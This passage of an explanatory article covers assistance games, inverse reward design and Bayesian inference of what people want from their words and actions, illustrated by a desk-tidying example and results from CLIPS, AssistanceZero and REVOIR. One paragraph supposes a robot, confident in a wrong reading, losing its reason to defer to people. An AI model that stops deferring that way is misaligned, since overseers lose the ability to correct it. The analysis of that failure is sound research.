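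$\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states, $\mathcal{A}^H$ and $\mathcal{A}^R$ are the two players' sets of actions, $T$ gives the probability of each next state, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. $\Theta$ is the set of possible preferences. At the start, the first state and one preference $\theta$ are drawn from the distribution $P_0$, and only the human sees $\theta$. Both players receive the same reward at every step, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$.

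In ordinary IRL, a robot that watched someone make coffee every morning might learn to want coffee for itself, whereas in this game it earns its reward by getting coffee for the person.

Games in which players hold private information are usually extremely hard to solve, because each player's best move can depend on everything that has happened so far. Here the only private information is $\theta$, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the game therefore reduces to a problem for a single decision-maker with $|\mathcal{S}| \cdot |\Theta|$ hidden states. The robot can play optimally by tracking the current state and its *belief*, the probability it assigns to each possible $\theta$.

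The human in the game also has a reason to teach. In one example, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If $\theta$ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so an expert working alone would make two staples. The robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. In the optimal solution, the human makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92.

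A person who knows that a robot is learning may choose informative actions instead of the ones that are best in themselves. In simulations of a navigation task with 500 randomly chosen rewards, demonstrations designed to teach gave the robot a significantly better estimate of the reward than expert demonstrations did. But a program played the human, and the theory assumes that the person and the robot can agree on their policies in advance, which a real person and a new household robot can't do.

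### A written reward as evidence

Even a written reward may be only a hint of what the designer wants. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer, Alice, whose robot has to reach a target across grass and dirt. Her reward works well in the world she has in mind, $\tilde M$, which contains no lava. The robot later encounters lava, to which her reward assigns an arbitrary value.

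The method treats Alice's reward as a *proxy* for the true one. Each reward is a weighted sum $w^\top \phi(\xi)$, where $\phi(\xi)$ counts features of the route $\xi$, such as how many grass cells it crosses. Let $\tilde w$ be Alice's weights and $\tilde\phi$ the average feature counts that they produce in $\tilde M$. She is more likely to choose weights that lead to good behaviour there, as judged by the true weights $w^*$:

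$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde\phi\big)$$

A higher $\beta$ means a more skilful designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that some candidate $w$ is the true reward:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi\big)}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w)$$

$P(w)$ is the candidate's probability beforehand, and $\tilde Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential over all the proxies that Alice could have written.

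Since $\tilde M$ contains no lava, every proxy produces a lava count of zero there, and the weight on lava drops out of the formula. Alice's reward is therefore no evidence of what she wants regarding lava, even though it assigns lava a number.

The robot then plans cautiously, scoring each step by the candidate reward that rates it lowest. If lava might be worth 0 or −10 points and going round it loses 2 points, the robot goes round. The same reasoning would protect the vase between the robot and the last red block, provided the robot knew that the person instructing it was picturing rooms without vases.

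In tests on grid worlds with 5% lava, the cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took the proxy literally. This held even when the cautious robot had no lava detector and received only 50 numbers describing each cell. Both robots did worse when the proxy relied on a classifier that could recognize only grass, dirt and target. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that caution would also make the robot avoid an unexpected pot of gold, and they expect follow-up questions to the designer to be important.

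### Tidying a desk

A small example with invented numbers shows when a question is worthwhile. Someone tells a robot, "Tidy the desk." Loose papers cover the desk, and there are two candidates for what the owner wants:

- Keep: the owner wants the papers in a neat stack. Stacking is worth 10, and throwing them away is worth −50.
- Discard: the owner wants the papers gone. Throwing them away is worth 10, and stacking is worth 4.

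From experience with other desks, the robot starts with a probability of 0.7 for "keep" and 0.3 for "discard". It also has a model of how owners speak. Owners who want their papers kept say "tidy the desk" 60% of the time, while those who want them gone say it 20% of the time and more often say "clear the desk". By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{keep} \mid \text{“tidy”}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.7}{0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.42}{0.48} = 0.875.$$

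Stacking the papers is now worth $0.875 \times 10 + 0.125 \times 4 = 9.25$ on average. Suppose the owner always answers questions truthfully, but the bother of being asked subtracts 1. If the robot asks, it then does the right thing and earns 10, so asking is worth $10 - 1 = 9$. This is less than 9.25, so the robot should stack the papers without asking.

Let $p$ be the probability of "keep". Stacking is worth $4 + 6p$, throwing away is worth $10 - 60p$, and asking is worth 9. Asking is therefore best when

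$$\frac{1}{60} < p < \frac{5}{6}.$$

Before the instruction, $p$ was 0.7, and the robot should have asked. The instruction raised $p$ above 5/6, so the robot no longer needed to. The two thresholds differ because throwing away a wanted letter does so much harm. The robot can stack papers without asking when it is 83% sure that the owner wants them kept, but it has to be more than 98% sure that the owner wants them gone before it throws them away without asking.

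If the owner says "clear the desk" instead, and 10% of the first group and 70% of the second use those words, $p$ falls to 0.25:

| Instruction | Probability of "keep" | Stack | Throw away | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tidy the desk" | 0.875 | 9.25 | −42.5 | 9 |
| "Clear the desk" | 0.25 | 5.5 | −5 | 9 |

An agent's best action can differ from the one that fits the most likely meaning of an instruction. If an owner tells a robot to "clear the desk", the owner most likely wants the papers gone, but the robot should still ask, or stack the papers if it can't ask.

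### What a single score leaves out

AGILE's discriminator could not make these choices. From mixed examples given by several people, it can learn that a bare desk and a neat stack both satisfy "clear the desk", just as it can learn rival conventions for "above". Both results then earn the same reward, so the agent will choose whichever is quicker to produce, and throwing everything in the bin may well be quicker than stacking it.

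The score doesn't reflect that the two results come from competing readings of the instruction, or that one mistake is much worse than the other. Asking a question also doesn't raise the score, because the desk looks the same afterward.

Training several discriminators and treating disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty would not help with this problem, because they would all learn from the same mixed examples and classify both desks as acceptable. The method could help with unfamiliar pictures.

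A learned reward could still be useful within the Bayesian approach. The agent could use a reward model to check whether a desk satisfies a precise reading of the instruction, such as "stack the papers and throw nothing away". It would keep the probability of each reading separately from the reward model.

### What a choice of words reveals

People often learn more from a sentence than it literally states. If someone says some of the apples are red, a listener usually concludes that not all are, because otherwise the speaker would have said "all". This is called *pragmatic* inference, in which the listener interprets words by considering what else the speaker could have said.

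Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, applied it to booking flights. A customer who asks for "the JetBlue flight" has picked out a flight, which may also happen to be expensive. But they named the airline and not the price, which suggests that the airline matters more to them. The model assumes that people choose an utterance $u$ partly to get the right flight now and partly to describe their preferences $\theta$:

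$$P(u \mid \theta) = \alpha\, P_{\text{action}}(u \mid \theta) + (1-\alpha)\, P_{\text{reward}}(u \mid \theta)$$

The experiments set $\alpha$ to 0.5. The listener applies Bayes' rule to this formula after every utterance.

The data came from pairs of online workers who played 813 games and produced 2,568 utterances. One player received random preferences over eight features, such as airline and price, and had to communicate them to the other while choosing among three flights at a time. The researchers then tested how often a model's inferred preferences picked the best of three flights in 1,000 new sets:

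| Evidence used | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Only the flight that the words pick out | 52.8% |
| Only what the words say about preferences | 57.8% |
| Both | 59.1% |

Guessing would score 33%. The full model did about as well as one that knew three of the eight preferences exactly. Most of the gain over the first row came from treating the words as a description of preferences. Combining the two sources added only 1.3 points, though this difference is statistically significant. The test also used the 91 games with the highest scores, in which people had communicated most effectively.

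Some of the remaining errors came from not knowing whether an utterance like "I like the cheap jetblue flight" expressed a liking for JetBlue or merely identified a flight. Choosing the better of the two simpler models in each round would have raised accuracy to 62.9%, but that requires knowing the true preferences.

### Instructions or descriptions

People can say what to do ("pick the spotted red mushroom") or describe what is good ("spots are worth +1"). Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, studied when each is more useful. Their answer depends on the *horizon* $H$, the number of choices that the listener will make before getting more advice. A helpful speaker maximises

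$$U = \frac{1}{H}\, U_{\text{present}} + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{H}\Big)\, U_{\text{future}},$$

where the two terms are the listener's expected rewards from the current choice and from later ones. With $H = 1$, only the mushrooms in front of the listener matter, and an instruction works best. As $H$ grows, a description becomes better because it also applies to mushrooms that nobody has seen yet.

In an experiment, 99 people each advised 28 tourists by choosing from menus of instructions and descriptions. They knew whether each tourist would visit zero, one or three more mushroom patches. They mostly gave instructions to tourists who would visit no more patches and descriptions to the others, as the theory predicts.

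The researchers then gave the 2,772 pieces of advice to several simulated listeners. One inferred both the reward and the speaker's horizon, taking an instruction as a sign that the speaker was thinking only of the present patch. This listener earned an average of 0.94 on future choices. Always picking the best mushroom would earn 1.75. A listener that knew the true horizon earned 0.93. The others, which took the advice literally or assumed a fixed horizon, earned between 0.79 and 0.91.

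By this account, people prefer to give instructions when they expect to supervise the agent closely. Someone who wanted a robot to work unattended would gain more from telling it what they care about than from giving it instructions. This is a limitation for AGILE, which learns from instructions alone.

### Combining words with actions

A person's actions can also clarify their words. If someone puts three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives", they probably want three of each. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an assistant, CLIPS, that makes such inferences. It assumes that the person has a goal $g$ and a plan $\pi$ for both partners, acts on their own part of the plan, and sometimes mentions a bit of it aloud. After seeing the actions $a_t^h$ and hearing the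 words $u_t$, CLIPS computes

$$P(g, \pi \mid a^h, u) \propto P(g, \pi) \prod_t P(u_t \mid s_t, \pi)\, P(a_t^h \mid s_t, \pi).$$

A language model estimates how likely someone with a given plan would be to give a particular instruction. The formula leaves out the assistant's own actions. If CLIPS counted them as evidence, it might infer from its own inaction so far that the person needed no help.

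CLIPS then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across the goals that remain plausible. When a player asked it to unlock "the red door" and there were two red doors, it chose the one that led to both gems the player might want.

The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles in which the player wants one of four gems behind locked doors, and on 25 simulated household tasks. They also showed the puzzles to 100 people. The table gives the average probability assigned to the true goal:

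| Who inferred the goal | Gem puzzles | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| CLIPS with words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| CLIPS with actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | – |
| People | 0.67 | – |

Even a perfect reasoner would score below 1, because some puzzles don't contain enough information to identify the goal. CLIPS's judgements also correlated with people's average ratings at 0.93. GPT-4V, an early language model that could read images, scored little better than the 0.25 expected from guessing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the spatial reasoning and planning in the puzzles may have been too hard for it, so its score may be a poor measure of how well it understood the words.

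### Larger games

The gem puzzles have four possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied assistance games to building houses in a version of Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. The assistant never sees the house plan. One neural network predicts the person's next actions and the rewards, and the assistant uses these predictions to search through possible courses of action.

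Working alone, a simulated person completed 70.8% of the house in 200 building actions. With the assistant's help, the two completed 79.8%, and the person took only 158 actions. The assistant built 27% of the house. An earlier assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, contributed nothing. It seems to have learned mainly that placing blocks without knowing the plan is usually a mistake.

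Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. The assistant also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks. The study shows that this kind of inference can work on a large scale, but not that it can handle language, because the players gave no verbal instructions.

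### Language models that ask

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the usual way of training chatbots discourages clarifying questions, because it rewards single replies that people rate highly. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, address this without retraining the model. Their system, REVOIR, has a language model propose several readings of a request in plain words and weight them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the answers that a user might give to a question, and asks only if

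$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[V^{\text{act}}(\text{after the answer})\big] - C_{\text{question}} - C_{\text{answer}}}_{V^{\text{ask}}} \;>\; V^{\text{act}}(\text{now}).$$

$V^{\text{act}}$ is the expected value of acting, and the two costs are the user's effort in reading the question and in replying. This is the rule from the desk example. Many earlier systems instead asked whatever would most reduce their uncertainty, even if the answer wouldn't change what they should do.

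ADAPT is a set of household tasks in which an assistant has to satisfy a user's preferences. REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of these preferences, while a model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about 6 points better than an assistant that always asked, so which questions the assistant asked probably mattered more than how many.

When users could easily correct a mistake, REVOIR often acted before asking, because it can learn as much from a correction as from an answer. That would make sense for stacking the papers on the desk but not for throwing them away.

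Ordinary reasoning models were worse at judging whether a clarifying question would help, and they generally asked fewer questions when given more reasoning effort. However, a language model played the user in these tests, and real people may give vaguer answers or lose patience.

*BALAR* (2026) describes a similar loop that keeps probabilities for several aspects of what a user might mean. The loop's questions can also be used to train a second model to ask questions directly, without running the loop.

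### A wrong model of the speaker

All these methods need a model of how people speak or act. If that model is wrong, the agent can draw wrong conclusions even from clear evidence. In the desk example, the robot assumes that 20% of owners who want their papers gone say "tidy the desk". If the true figure is 80%, the correct probability of "keep" is 0.64, and the robot should ask. Instead, it calculates 0.875 and goes ahead.

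The mushroom study shows how hard such errors are to avoid. Sumers and colleagues set the horizon themselves, yet the listener that had to infer it did slightly better than the one that was given it. Participants evidently didn't follow the theory exactly. They also preferred true descriptions to exaggerated ones that would have earned the tourists more.

Using a language model as the speaker model gives much wider coverage, but it replaces an explicit assumption with one that is harder to inspect. More data about what people say and do can't fully solve the problem either, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of wishes and habits.

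### A wish that is not on the list

The true reward may also be missing from the candidates. Suppose the owner is halfway through sorting the papers and wants them left where they are. The robot gave this possibility a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule multiplies that zero by the likelihood of each new piece of evidence, so it stays zero. The robot can become very confident in one of two wrong answers and so lose its reason to defer to people, which depended on its uncertainty.

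Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a version of the lava robot that receives only the colour of each cell, as red, green and blue values. Probably no weighted sum of those three numbers would come close to the true reward, so the robot could not find that reward by inference over such sums, however careful.

REVOIR's language model can propose new readings during the conversation, which reduces this risk. An open question helps more than a choice between two options, because the owner can reply, "Neither, leave it alone." But the robot asks only if it estimates that the answer will be useful, and it bases that estimate on the readings already on its list.

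### The cost of computing

Exact solutions are feasible only for small problems. Inverse reward design must solve a planning problem for each reward it considers. CLIPS goes through every possible goal and plan, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say stops working when there are too many. AssistanceZero avoids this by using a neural network, but the network's predictions may be wrong for houses unlike those in its training data.

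Nguyen-Hien and colleagues limit the computation by considering only a few readings and looking only one question ahead. As a result, REVOIR can miss questions that are useful only in combination. If a robot needs to know both which papers are drafts and whether the owner still wants drafts, either answer alone might not change what it should do, so it might ask neither question.
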